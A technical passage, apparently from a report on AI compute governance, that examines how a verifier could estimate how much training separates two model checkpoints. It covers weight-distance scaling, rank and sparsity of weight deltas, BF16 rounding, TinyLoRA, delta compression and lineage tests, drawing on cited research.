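To set an upper limit on the amount of training, the verifier needs facts that the two sets of weights don't contain. Even if it has the training code, the batch size, the weight decay and the optimizer's state at the snapshot, it still needs a known learning-rate schedule with a minimum, a known data order and assurance that there were no other runs.

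The minimum matters because an update with a learning rate of zero changes nothing. If the schedule allowed such updates, the model could be identical after 500 updates and after 50,000. A rate just above zero isn't enough either. Thudi and colleagues explain that repeating the same update on different hardware gives slightly different weights, so a verifier has to tolerate small mismatches. The updates must be large enough to distinguish from those mismatches.

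A developer who can choose the data during training can pick batches whose updates largely cancel. Thudi and colleagues describe a finding by Shumailov and colleagues that someone who controls only the order of the training data can slow or stop learning. Fixing the data order in advance keeps the developer from choosing batches during training. If the schedule and starting state are also fixed, training can follow only one path from the snapshot, apart from hardware noise.

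The verifier can then repeat the training and see when it reaches the later model. If the pause allows 500 updates, the verifier never has to run more than 500, because if the later model hasn't appeared by then, the developer's account is wrong. Small repairs therefore take little compute to check, even for a model that took an enormous amount to train.

The repeat shows that 500 updates were enough to produce the later model, but it doesn't rule out that the developer ran something else as well. To rule that out, the verifier needs evidence about all the chips the developer could have used, including those running small experiments or training other models. Training records could supply the schedule and the data order, but a developer could provide complete and honest records of the 500 updates while leaving out the million earlier ones.

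## Reading the amount of training from distance and weight statistics

The two checkpoints might support a useful estimate of the amount of training, though they can't give the verifier an upper bound. Making that estimate requires knowing how far weights usually move in a given number of updates. Researchers have measured this in runs with a known number of updates, mostly using networks far smaller than a frontier model. Weight changes carry information about the length of a run, but how to interpret them depends heavily on the training settings.

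### How weight distance grows with the number of updates

Over long stretches, real training often follows a more general rule than the random walk described earlier,

distance² ∝ k^c,

where k is the number of updates since the snapshot and c is an exponent that somebody has to measure. With c = 1, the weights spread like a random walk. With c = 2, they move in a straight line at constant speed. With c below 1, later updates undo part of what earlier ones did. A verifier who knew c, and also knew the distance after some given number of updates, could solve for k.

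Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, came close to the verifier's situation by resuming the training of finished models. They trained five standard image-recognition networks for ten more epochs (passes through the training data), using gradient descent with momentum and the settings from the end of the original training. The networks' performance had already stopped improving, but their weights kept moving. Each update stayed roughly the same length, and the squared distance from the starting weights followed a power law. Weight distance can therefore reveal training that a test of the model's abilities would miss.

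The exponent is harder to determine. For one of the networks, ResNet-18, Kunin and colleagues varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, the batch size from 32 to 1,024 and the momentum from 0.8 to 0.99, one at a time. Each run lasted two epochs, or about 10,000 updates at the default batch size of 256. Any one of the three settings could determine whether the run spread faster or slower than a random walk. A higher learning rate lowered c, because large steps overshoot the low point of the error surface and the next steps come back, so successive updates cancel. Momentum acts through the same mechanism. Batch size had no consistent effect.

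They had more success in predicting the length of a single update. According to their theory, its average square is

η² / (S(1 − β²)) × a constant,

where S is the batch size and β the momentum. They estimated the constant from one resumed run, and the formula then matched the update lengths they measured at the other settings. A verifier could calibrate the formula in the same way, with a short run from the snapshot. But the theory gives no explicit value for c, so the verifier would know how long each update was without knowing how the updates added up.

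Measuring the exponent c on a short run doesn't solve this. Kunin and colleagues found that the fitted exponent rose with the length of the run, though by less and less. A verifier who applied the value from a short run to a longer one would use too low an exponent and overestimate the number of updates, which could put an honest developer under suspicion.

In training from scratch, the exponent can change in the opposite direction. Chen, Qu and Gong (2021), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, trained image networks for 500 epochs and measured the distance between checkpoints up to 1,000 updates apart. In their main example, a 14-layer network with a learning rate of 0.1, the exponent was above 1 early in training for all but the shortest gaps. After about 21,000 updates, the network was in a slower phase, with an exponent of 0.78. At a learning rate of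 0.001, the exponent was 2 during the first 5,000 updates, so the weights were moving in nearly a straight line. Networks trained at rates below 0.05 did not reach the slow phase within the 500 epochs. Batch size mattered less here, since varying it between 128 and 1,024 changed the early exponent by no more than about 15% either way.

These differences greatly affect the estimate. Suppose the verifier trains the snapshot for 100 updates and measures how far it moves, and the later model is ten times as far from the snapshot.

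| Exponent c | Estimated number of updates |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.78 | about 37,000 |

Chen and colleagues observed both the highest and the lowest of these exponents in the same kind of network. To choose between them, the verifier would need to know the learning rate and how far training had already progressed.

The verifier also has only one pair of checkpoints. Chen and colleagues averaged over many pairs because their curves from single starting points were too noisy to use. Kunin and colleagues did fit curves from single starting points, so the noise may be less of a problem for finished models at low learning rates. Neither group used AdamW. Its weight decay bounds the distance in a long run, so c falls toward zero.

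### Movement and weight size in language models

EleutherAI published checkpoints from throughout the training of Pythia, its family of open language models. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) examined Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million weights, using checkpoints 1,000 updates apart. For each weight, it compared the direction of movement over one interval with the direction over the next five. If the two were unrelated, about half the weights would keep their direction.

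In the large matrices of the smallest model, the share of weights that kept their direction soon fell below half and stayed there, so the distance between two checkpoints understates the length of the path between them even more than in a random walk. Biases and normalization weights kept their direction more often than the large matrices did in 29 of 32 comparisons, which covered both Pythia and a set of small image models. In the image models, the share of weights that kept their direction also had a correlation of 0.978 with the ratio of distance to path length.

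That makes biases and normalization weights promising for a verifier to examine, especially since developers often exempt them from weight decay. But the measurements also varied with the optimizer, the momentum and the weight decay. In one image model, training with Muon kept the share near half, while Adam's share was lower than plain gradient descent's over most of the range where the two could be compared. The share also changed within a single run. In the attention matrices of the smallest Pythia model, it began to rise at around 50,000 updates, peaked near 75,000 and then fell. Wang and colleagues needed a series of checkpoints to observe these patterns, and they note that the results depend on the spacing between checkpoints.

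The size of the weights is an even simpler statistic, and the verifier can compute it for each checkpoint separately. Ding (2026), in *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*, fitted a standard statistical distribution to the sizes of the weights in each matrix and tracked its scale, a measure of how large a typical weight is. In four Pythia models with up to a billion weights, the scale rose, peaked between 20,000 and 50,000 updates, and then declined toward a floor. The same scale can therefore occur both before and after the peak, so a verifier who found that the snapshot and the later model had the same scale couldn't conclude that little training lay between them.

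Ding also trained a 70-million-weight model of the same design for 20,000 updates. The root mean square of its weights changed as follows.

| Updates | Root mean square weight |
|---|---|
| 250 | 0.021 |
| 2,500 | 0.045 |
| 5,000 | 0.066 |
| 10,000 | 0.084 |
| 20,000 | 0.087 |

The statistic tripled in the first quarter of this run, so it would be informative there, but it rose by less than 4% in the second half. The learning rate had a much larger effect. Across three learning rates, the peak of the fitted scale ranged from 0.031 to 0.187, a factor of six. Ding also saw signs that the peak depends on the training data, but did not run a controlled test.

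The growth came mainly from updates that pushed weights further in the direction they already pointed. In the first 5,000 updates, this push made up between 88% and 94% of the forces acting on the weights' overall size. Noise, which makes the weights larger in the previous section's random-walk model, made up only about 4%. By the end of the run, the push and weight decay were almost in balance. A snapshot of a finished model has probably passed the stage of rapid growth, after which weight size is of little use for estimating further training.

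### Estimators trained on runs of known length

A single statistic may be too crude, but a combination of many could work better. Several researchers have looked for such combinations in large populations of small networks. They saved each network's weights after every epoch, so they knew how much training each checkpoint had received.

Schürholt and Borth (2020), in *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress*, began with the easier task of putting the checkpoints of one run in order. They trained 250 networks of each of two designs, one convolutional and one simple fully connected, to recognize handwritten digits. Networks of the same design differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights. The distances between checkpoints were enough to sort every checkpoint into its correct run. In the convolutional networks, the weights moved less in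 each successive epoch, so distance also helped to show the order. Schürholt and Borth recovered 69% of the epoch-to-epoch sequence from the full weights and 73% after compressing them. In the fully connected networks, the weights were still moving substantially in the last epochs, and the figure was at most 36%.

Even with a perfect ordering, the verifier wouldn't know the amount of training, and producing that ordering would require many checkpoints from the same run. These networks were also tiny, with 1,376 and 2,160 weights.

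Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, predicted the epoch itself from a single checkpoint. They trained a neural network, the encoder, to compress the weights of other networks into a short list of numbers, and then fitted a linear formula to predict the epoch from those numbers. They scored the predictions with R², which is 100% if every prediction is right, 0% if the predictions are only as accurate as always guessing the average epoch, and negative if they are less accurate than that.

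The table compares the encoder with a much simpler method that uses only summary statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean and variance.

| Test networks | Encoder | Simple statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Toy shapes, only the seed varies | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| Handwritten digits, only the seed varies | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Toy shapes, three settings vary as well | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| Four image datasets, seven settings vary | 50–53% | 30–38% |

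When only the seed varied, the estimators were very accurate. The toy-shape networks trained for 75 epochs, so an R² of 97% corresponds to a typical error of about 4 epochs. When the learning rate, the initialization method and the activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) also varied, the typical error was about 20 epochs, only slightly better than the error of about 22 from always guessing the middle of the run. Most of what the estimators had learned about epochs under one recipe did not help once the recipe changed.

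The scores in the table all come from test networks drawn from the same population as the training networks. Schürholt and colleagues also took estimators trained on digit-recognition networks and applied them to networks with the same design and range of settings that had been trained on other images. A variant of the encoder that scored 34.7% on the digit networks scored 6.9% on networks trained on pictures of clothing, 9% on house numbers and −13% on photographs of objects. The simple statistics scored slightly lower on the digit networks, at 32.2%, but did better on the other three, at 27.8%, 13.4% and 19.2%. The more elaborate estimator could therefore be the worse choice for a verifier facing an unfamiliar model.

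The encoder could also recover some information about the learning rate, which the verifier needs to calculate the minimum number of updates. In the four populations where seven settings varied, the R² for the learning rate was between 37% and 49%, which is too low to prove that a declared rate is false.

*Hyper-Representations* (Schürholt, 2024), a dissertation that builds on this work, extends the prediction of model properties to populations of ResNet-18 networks and lists the state of training among the properties the method reveals. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier examples is about 6,000 times larger. Training a population of models that size would be extremely expensive.

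### Counting fine-tuning images from a LoRA delta

The estimators above work from one set of weights, but the verifier also has the snapshot and can work from the delta. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) uses the delta to estimate how many images somebody used to fine-tune an image generator. This could, for example, help a stock-photo agency charge for the images used. The paper's method, DSiRe, applies to LoRA, which restricts each matrix's delta to a chosen small rank. At rank 32, a delta has at most 32 nonzero singular values, however large the matrix is.

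DSiRe needs reference models, so Salama and colleagues first fine-tuned copies of the same image generator on known numbers of images and recorded the singular values in each layer. Given a new model, DSiRe finds the reference model with the most similar singular values for each layer. Its estimate is the number of fine-tuning images that occurs most often among these matches.

In the main tests, the reference models came from 15 collections of images and the test models from 35 others. All were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator. For comparison, Salama and colleagues ran the same vote using only the size of each layer's weight changes.

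| Possible numbers of images | Correct answers | Mean error, DSiRe | Mean error, size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 69% | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 86% | 1.48 | 1.56 |
| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 92% | 41.77 | 68.62 |

DSiRe was limited to the five or six numbers in each row, so random guessing would be right 17% to 20% of the time. This restriction makes the errors look smaller than they might be in practice. In the last row, DSiRe was right 92% of the time, so a mean error of 41.77 implies that the wrong answers were off by more than 500 images on average. If somebody had used 250 images, DSiRe could only have returned one of the listed numbers, all of which would be wrong.

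For a verifier, the most important finding is that models trained on more images had smaller deltas when Salama and colleagues kept the number of updates and the other settings the same. They attribute this to a model overfitting faster to a handful of images, which makes its weights change more. All the models in such a comparison took about the same amount of compute, because a run with one image repeats that image. DSiRe therefore measures how varied the training data was rather than how much training took place. A verifier who assumed that a larger delta meant more training would have wrongly concluded that some of these equally long runs were longer than others.

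DSiRe still worked after some changes in the recipe. On the range from 1 to 50 images, a different batch size lowered accuracy from 86% to 82%, and random seeds lowered it by about 4 points. At rank 16, accuracy rose from 78% for checkpoints after 300 updates to 87% after 1,400. Accuracy was highest for the longest run, not for the standard recipe's 1,200 updates, which suggests that the reference models had the same number of updates as the test models. If so, the experiment doesn't show how DSiRe would perform when the number of updates is unknown, as it is for the verifier.

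The method needed few reference models. Accuracy was still 86% with references from five image collections, and around 80% with one. This is encouraging for cases where each reference run is expensive, as long as the verifier knows which training recipe to copy.

It was also easy to defeat. When Salama and colleagues added mirror images of the training pictures, a common way to get more out of a small dataset, accuracy fell from 86% to 60% and the mean error tripled to 4.62 images. They chose mirroring to avoid harming the training or the quality of the generated pictures. A developer could do something similar for ordinary reasons, and one that wanted to mislead a verifier would have many more options.

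### Reference runs for a frontier model

Tests on language models have so far not tried to estimate the amount of training. *WARP* (2026) describes a method for recovering the mixture of data used to fine-tune a model, and tests it on GPT-2-Small, a language model from 2019. The method compares the model's weights with reference checkpoints, and its mixture estimates held up whether the reference checkpoints came from 9, 12 or 18 epochs of training. That robustness is useful for identifying data, but it also means that the method is not designed to distinguish a short run from one twice as long. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) looks for data that would have the same effect as the original fine-tuning data. Its method assumes that the investigator already knows the starting weights, the optimizer and the number of updates, which is what the verifier is trying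 to estimate.

Nobody appears to have published a test of an estimator for the number of updates between two checkpoints of a large language model. Researchers could build such an estimator from public checkpoints such as Pythia's, but the results from small networks suggest that it would work well only on models trained with a recipe similar to theirs. Frontier developers use different optimizers, data and learning-rate schedules, and they rarely publish all of them.

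A more practical option is to make the reference runs from the snapshot. Suppose the developer declares 500 updates and hands over the training code, the settings and a sample of the data. The verifier could resume training from the snapshot, save a checkpoint every 50 updates and measure how the delta grows. It could then check whether the later model's delta is about as large as the reference run's at 500 updates, and whether the singular values are similar. The verifier doesn't need the same batches in the same order, as it would to repeat the developer's run exactly.

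A reference run for a small repair would take modest compute. With 70 billion weights and 4 million tokens per batch, 500 updates take 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 580 hours, so a thousand such chips could finish in around 35 minutes. A reference run for a gap of 500,000 updates would take a thousand times as much compute, so the verifier would have to extrapolate from a shorter run, and the estimate would be subject to the uncertainty about the exponent c.

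This kind of estimate could expose a careless false declaration. If a developer declares 500 updates, but reference runs of that length cover only a tenth of the later model's distance from the snapshot, the developer would need to explain the gap. But the comparison holds only if the developer used the recipe it declared. If it trained at a tenth of the declared learning rate, each update would be about a tenth as long. If the weights also spread like a random walk, they would need 100 times as many updates to cover the same distance, so a run of 50,000 updates would end about as far from the snapshot as the declared run of 500.

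## Low-rank and sparse weight changes in controlled runs

Two weight deltas of the same size can have very different structures. Some training methods change almost every weight slightly, while others change only a few weights, or change many weights but in only a few independent directions. Researchers have measured these patterns in models trained with known methods. One can infer a good deal from the patterns about how a developer trained a model, but little about how long the training lasted.

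### Rank and LoRA

Both of these deltas have a Euclidean length of 0.05. The first is the delta from the opening example.

```
     rank 2                 rank 1
 0.03     0.00         0.01     0.02
 0.00    -0.04         0.02     0.04
```

In the first delta, neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. In the second, the bottom row is twice the top row, so the matrix has only one independent direction and its rank is 1. The rank is also the number of nonzero singular values, which are 0.04 and 0.03 for the first delta and 0.05 and 0 for the second. The squares of the singular values add up to the delta's squared Euclidean length.

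LoRA keeps the original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A with r columns and B with r rows. The trained model uses W + AB. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and r = 16, A and B together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The weight change AB has rank at most 16.

Every LoRA update changes A and B, but the rank of their product never exceeds r, however many updates are made. A rank-16 delta therefore suggests that the developer restricted training to 16 directions, but does not show how long the training lasted. The developer can also add a finished delta to the weights and start again with a new A and B. After k such rounds the total delta has rank at most kr, so a rank-64 delta could come from one rank-64 run or from four rank-16 runs.

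A full-rank delta doesn't indicate long training either. Each token in a batch adds a rank-1 matrix to the gradient, so a single update on a few thousand tokens can make a full-rank change to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix.

A low-rank weight change doesn't prove that the developer used LoRA. In *Behemoth* (2026), full fine-tuning of a small model to change a single fact produced deltas in which fewer than 40 of 256 directions captured 95% of the change. A developer can also lower the rank after training. *Delta-SVD* (2025) describes fully fine-tuning image generators, then deleting the weakest directions of the delta. This reduced the stored delta to a seventh of its original size without reducing image fidelity.

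Unchanged layers can also suggest that a run used LoRA. In an RL experiment in *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), LoRA left the embedding and output layers bit-for-bit identical, whereas full fine-tuning changed both. LoRA also moved the weights only about a seventh as far, so a verifier who used the same distance scale for both runs would underestimate the amount of training in the LoRA run.

### The rank of full fine-tuning

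When a developer trains all the weights, the measured rank of the weight change depends on how the verifier counts it. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fully fine-tuned two small language models. In one of them, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 97% of the weight change's singular values were at least a hundredth of the largest, compared with 99.6% for random noise. By this measure, the weight change looks almost random.

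A second measure, stable rank, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, and it gives very different results. For the two small deltas above, it is 1.56 and 1. Altaf found that the stable rank of the fine-tuning delta was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The delta had a few strong directions and many weak ones, so a simple count mostly counted the weak ones.

Altaf also varied the training data and, in one case, the length of the run. The table gives the stable rank for Qwen2.5-0.5B as a share of the maximum possible.

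| Training data | Updates | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | about 700 | 0.094 |
| Python code, longer run | about 1,850 | 0.114 |
| Instructions and answers | about 1,850 | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia text | about 2,000 | 0.093 |
| Wikipedia text with the words scrambled | about 2,000 | 0.042 |
| None (random noise) | – | 0.436 |

Training on code for more than twice as long raised the stable rank by about a fifth. Scrambling the words lowered it by more than half with about the same number of updates. A verifier might learn something about the length of the run from the stable rank if they knew the data. Otherwise, it would mostly reflect the data.

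### RL changes fewer weights

A delta can also be sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after RL, counting preference-tuning methods such as DPO and KTO as RL. RL had changed about 5% to 30% of the weights, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, had changed 85% to 94%.

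The RL deltas were nevertheless almost full rank, at 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum in the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report rank. A sparse delta need not be low-rank. For example, the first small delta above has rank 2 even though half its entries are zero.

The low end of the range depends heavily on how changed weights are counted. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. By that standard, one KTO model had changed 4% of its weights, but with a tolerance a thousand times smaller the figure was 28%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted every difference visible in the stored files. In their set of models, RL had changed between 8% and 64% of the weights, and supervised fine-tuning between 81% and 99%. RL therefore still changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning under the stricter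 count, but the 5% figure no longer holds.

The share of weights that changed gives some indication of how long a run was. Zhu and colleagues examined five models that different groups had trained with RL from the same 1.5-billion-weight starting point. In the two from ProRL, a project with unusually long runs of more than 3,000 updates, 62% and 64% of the weights had changed, compared with 46% to 55% in the other three. But the runs also differed in data and method, and most of the sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in their own experiments.

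In other comparisons, run length is an even weaker guide to how many weights changed. Mukherjee and colleagues followed one RL run, PRIME, through 21 checkpoints. The share of changed weights rose early on, then levelled off at around 20%. Another 8% of the weights had received updates that cancelled out. DeepSeek's R1-Zero received more than twenty times as many updates as PRIME, yet only 14% of its weights changed. R1-Zero is a much larger model, and within a model family, a smaller share of weights tended to change in larger models.

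Mukherjee and colleagues think the main cause of sparsity is training on text close to what the model would already write. RL does this automatically, because the model learns from its own answers. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers changed 9% of the weights in one case, while DPO on unfamiliar text changed 93%. A developer's choice of data can therefore greatly affect the share of weights that change.

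### What rounding to BF16 hides

Rounding explains much of this sparsity. Developers usually store and run models in BF16, a 16-bit format with only 7 bits for the digits after the leading one, so it has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Near 0.01, neighboring values are 0.009949, 0.010010 and 0.010071, about 0.00006 apart.

At the RL learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical Adam update moves a weight by 0.000003, which is a twentieth of the gap between adjacent rounded values near 0.01. A weight that starts at 0.010010 and always moves in the same direction needs 11 such updates before its rounded value changes. Miahi and Belilovsky, who approximate the threshold as 1/256 of the weight's size, get about 13.

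Training programs usually avoid losing these small changes by keeping a second copy of the weights, called the master weights, in the more precise FP32 format. Each update changes the master weights, which the program then rounds to BF16 to run the model. Miahi and Belilovsky measured how many BF16 weights changed in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, over 400 RL updates each. About 99% of the gradient entries were nonzero at each update, but about 99% of the BF16 weights stayed the same. Between checkpoints eight updates apart, more than 98% of the BF16 weights were identical.

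Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, looked at the same updates in several formats while training a 30-billion-weight model with GRPO.

| Format | Weights that change in one update |
|---|---|
| FP32 master weights | 99.5% |
| FP16 | 2.4% |
| BF16 | 0.6% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

By the tenth update, about three quarters of the BF16 weights that changed in a typical matrix had also changed in earlier updates. The total number of changed weights therefore grows more slowly than the number of updates.

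A verifier who compares two BF16 files can miss training in any weight that hasn't yet crossed a rounding boundary. The verifier can also overestimate training, because a tiny update can push a master weight across a nearby boundary and change the stored weight by the full gap between adjacent BF16 values. The verifier should therefore subtract one gap from the observed change before calculating a minimum number of updates. For a weight near 0.01, with Adam's limit of 1.41η per update and η = 3 × 10⁻⁶, skipping this subtraction could add about 14 updates to the minimum.

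Rounding can also make a LoRA delta appear to have full rank once the developer merges it into a BF16 file, because it adds a small error to each weight and these errors spread across many directions. Altaf compared the published stages of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, with simulated rounding errors. Only 3% of the directions in the delta from its RL stage were stronger than anything rounding alone could produce.

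Comparing FP32 master weights would avoid most of these problems, but the developer has to commit to them at the time of the snapshot. Many different sets of master weights round to the same BF16 file, so the hash of that file doesn't show which set the developer had. If a developer trains without master weights, some updates are permanently lost. In Altaf's first experiments, which stored weights only in BF16, between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed.

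### Learning to reason with 26 bytes

RL can also improve a model through a change that takes very little space to describe. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights, by adjusting only 13 numbers. These take up 26 bytes in BF16.

Their method, TinyLoRA, restricts LoRA much further. It changes each matrix W by

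UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W and describe its two strongest directions. The P matrices are small, random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v, which many weight matrices can share.

The 26 bytes hold 13 shared numbers, which can alter every entry in the 196 Qwen2.5-7B matrices of the kind TinyLoRA adapts. To reconstruct the change from those bytes, a verifier would also need the snapshot and the P matrices. Without the P matrices, the verifier would see 196 deltas, each of rank 2 or less before rounding.

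Morris and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on difficult mathematics problems and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Numbers trained | Average score | Share of full training's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | – |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 392 | 54.4 | 95% |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% |
| 7.6 billion (full training) | 55.2 | 100% |

The scores for the untrained model and for full training come from an earlier paper whose training settings Morris and colleagues followed, so differences in testing could affect the comparison. Two of the six benchmarks, the competition tests AMC23 and AIME24, accounted for nearly two thirds of the gain from training 13 numbers.

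The paper gives two different baselines for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For a separate experiment with training on GSM8K alone, the text reports 76% for the untrained model and 91% for the 13-number model, a gain of 15 points. The benchmark table reports 88.2% before training and 91.8% after, a gain of 3.6 points. The 76% may be a mix-up, because the same table lists 76.0% for a smaller model with 3 billion weights. The six-benchmark average uses the higher baseline, so the discrepancy doesn't inflate it.

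Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach similar performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to the results of full training. If that trend continues, frontier models may need very few.

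TinyLoRA also makes the minimum number of updates harder to calculate, because Adam's limit applies to the trained parameters, not the merged weights. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), a follow-up study, estimates that one update changes the small matrix in the middle of the formula by about ηr√u, where r is the matrix's width. U, Σ and V then determine how far each merged weight moves. A verifier who assumed ordinary training could therefore overestimate the minimum.

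### Why RL may need so little change

Morris and colleagues attribute their result to the amount of useful information the model receives. In RL with a right-or-wrong score, each answer supplies at most one bit, so eight answers to a problem supply at most 8 bits. They supply fewer if most of the answers receive the same score. If each answer has a 90% chance of being correct, the eight scores carry about 3.8 bits. The text of the answers doesn't add useful information by itself, because the model wrote it.

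In supervised training, the model learns from a written solution, which may contain hundreds of bits. Only some of those bits help solve problems, but training doesn't separate them from the rest, so the model also has to learn details of wording and style. Morris and colleagues therefore expect supervised training to need a larger change than RL. In their GSM8K experiment, a model with 13 trained numbers scored 83% after supervised training and 91% after RL. With 120 trained numbers, the scores were 84% and 95%. They estimate that supervised training needs changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

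The argument makes a small change plausible, but doesn't explain why 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, are enough. The run on difficult problems used 8,523 problems, three times each, with eight answers each time. The resulting 205,000 or so scores could contain up to 26 kilobytes of information, about a thousand times more than the 13 numbers can hold.

There is also evidence that the contrast isn't really between RL and supervised training. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a 4-billion-weight model using RL and ordinary LoRA, then used TinyLoRA to train a fresh copy of the original model to match it. The copy wrote its own answers, and the trained model provided guidance on every token. This guidance contains far more information than one score per answer, yet on mathematics problems the copy earned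 rewards about 10% higher than a model trained directly using RL with TinyLoRA.

This fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that training on text like the model's own leaves most weights unchanged. Morris and colleagues used solutions from other sources in their supervised runs, and they acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might work differently. A verifier shouldn't assume that a tiny delta came from RL.

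### Compressing a delta after training

A developer can also train normally and then make the delta smaller or simpler. Researchers developed such methods to store many fine-tuned versions of one model in less space. In 2023, Yu and colleagues introduced DARE, which deletes a random 90% or even 99% of a delta's entries and enlarges the rest to compensate. The fine-tuned models they tested lost little of their ability. *Skill Weaving* (2026) describes BitDelta, a 2024 method that reduces each entry to a single bit recording whether the weight went up or down. A shared scale gives the size of the change.

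Newer methods are designed to preserve more detail. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) uses a separate scale for each row or column. For an 8-billion-weight model, the stored delta takes 2.97 gigabytes, about a fifth of the full model's size, and the average benchmark score is slightly higher than with BitDelta. *D-QRELO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts with one-bit entries and then adds a low-rank correction for the remaining error.

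Li and colleagues developed their method because earlier ones failed on models fine-tuned on large datasets. More data produced deltas with larger entries and larger singular values, which were harder to compress. Compressibility might therefore help estimate the amount of training. In DSiRe's tests on image generators, however, more images produced smaller deltas when the number of updates stayed the same. The two results may be compatible if the larger datasets in the language-model study also meant more updates.

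After compression, sparsity and rank no longer describe the training. A developer could run full fine-tuning, apply DARE and release a model in which 90% of the weights match the snapshot. Compression could also make an honest developer appear to have trained more than they did. When DARE deletes 90% of the entries in the weight change, it multiplies the rest by ten. A weight that moved by 0.0003 in training would then appear to have moved by 0.003, and with the settings from the earlier example, the minimum number of updates would rise from 71 to 708.

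The developer can also shrink the whole delta. Altaf scaled down the difference between the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-0.6B by about a quarter. The resulting model was closer to the base, and its GSM8K score rose from 62.3% to 65.8%, though its accuracy on a set of harder science questions seemed to fall by about 3 points.

### Whether a small delta means little compute or little gain

A small delta doesn't imply that the developer used little compute. Suppose the answers in the 13-number run averaged 500 tokens. Under the earlier accounting for RL with a reference model, training all the weights would take about 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training only 13 numbers cuts the number of trained parameters by a factor of nearly 600 million, but it reduces compute by only about a fifth, to 6.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The run no longer has to compute gradients for the frozen weights, but the model still has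 to generate every answer and backpropagate the error through its layers.

A highly compressible weight change doesn't imply a small gain in ability either. The 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain from full training, and Zhu, Alur and Kang found similar results outside mathematics. Their student models kept 84% to 97% of the RL-trained models' performance in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, although their deltas compressed to about 1/15,000 of the size on average.

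The size of a delta does not show whether the model improved. Altaf added random noise to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the real post-training delta in every matrix. The model's GSM8K score fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the instruct version, which has the real delta, scored 64.5%.

A small weight change is also hard to detect when it is added to a larger one. In OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning changed the weights by 9.8% of their overall size, while the later DPO and RL stages each changed them by less than 0.5%. If two changes point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add, so a further change of 0.5% would raise the total only from 9.8% to about 9.81%. If a pause allowed the supervised stage, the verifier would be very unlikely to detect the RL stage from the total distance.

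The size of a delta limits how much new information it can contain. If 26 bytes are enough to reconstruct the later model from the snapshot, training can't have added a textbook's worth of facts. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training mostly changed how it used that knowledge, perhaps by encouraging longer answers. But a frontier snapshot may have a lot of ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out, so a pause agreement that permitted any sufficiently small weight change could still allow a large increase in what the model can do.

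## Lineage tests and disputed origins among released models

A verifier can get a much clearer answer about whether two models are related than about how much training separates them. Many released models come with little documentation, and some developers have faced accusations of presenting a fine-tuned copy as original work. Researchers have responded with lineage tests, which check whether one model's weights descend from another's or whether both share an ancestor. These tests can detect a relationship even after very long further training, which makes them useful in disputes over origins but poor at measuring how much training took place.

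### Testing for independence by shuffling hidden units

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models started from separate random weights. The method relies on the order of a network's hidden units being arbitrary. Each layer of a language model has thousands of these units, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. Reordering the units and moving their weights with them doesn't change the model's outputs.

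Ordinary training keeps units in the same order, so after fine-tuning, the 17th unit in a layer still resembles the 17th unit in the same layer of the original model. In two models that started separately, the 17th units have no more in common than any other pair of units.

The 2-by-2 matrix from the opening example shows the effect if each row stands for one hidden unit. The snapshot and the later model are 0.05 apart, but swapping the snapshot's two rows raises the distance to 0.90. If the models were unrelated, a swap would be as likely to lower the distance as to raise it.

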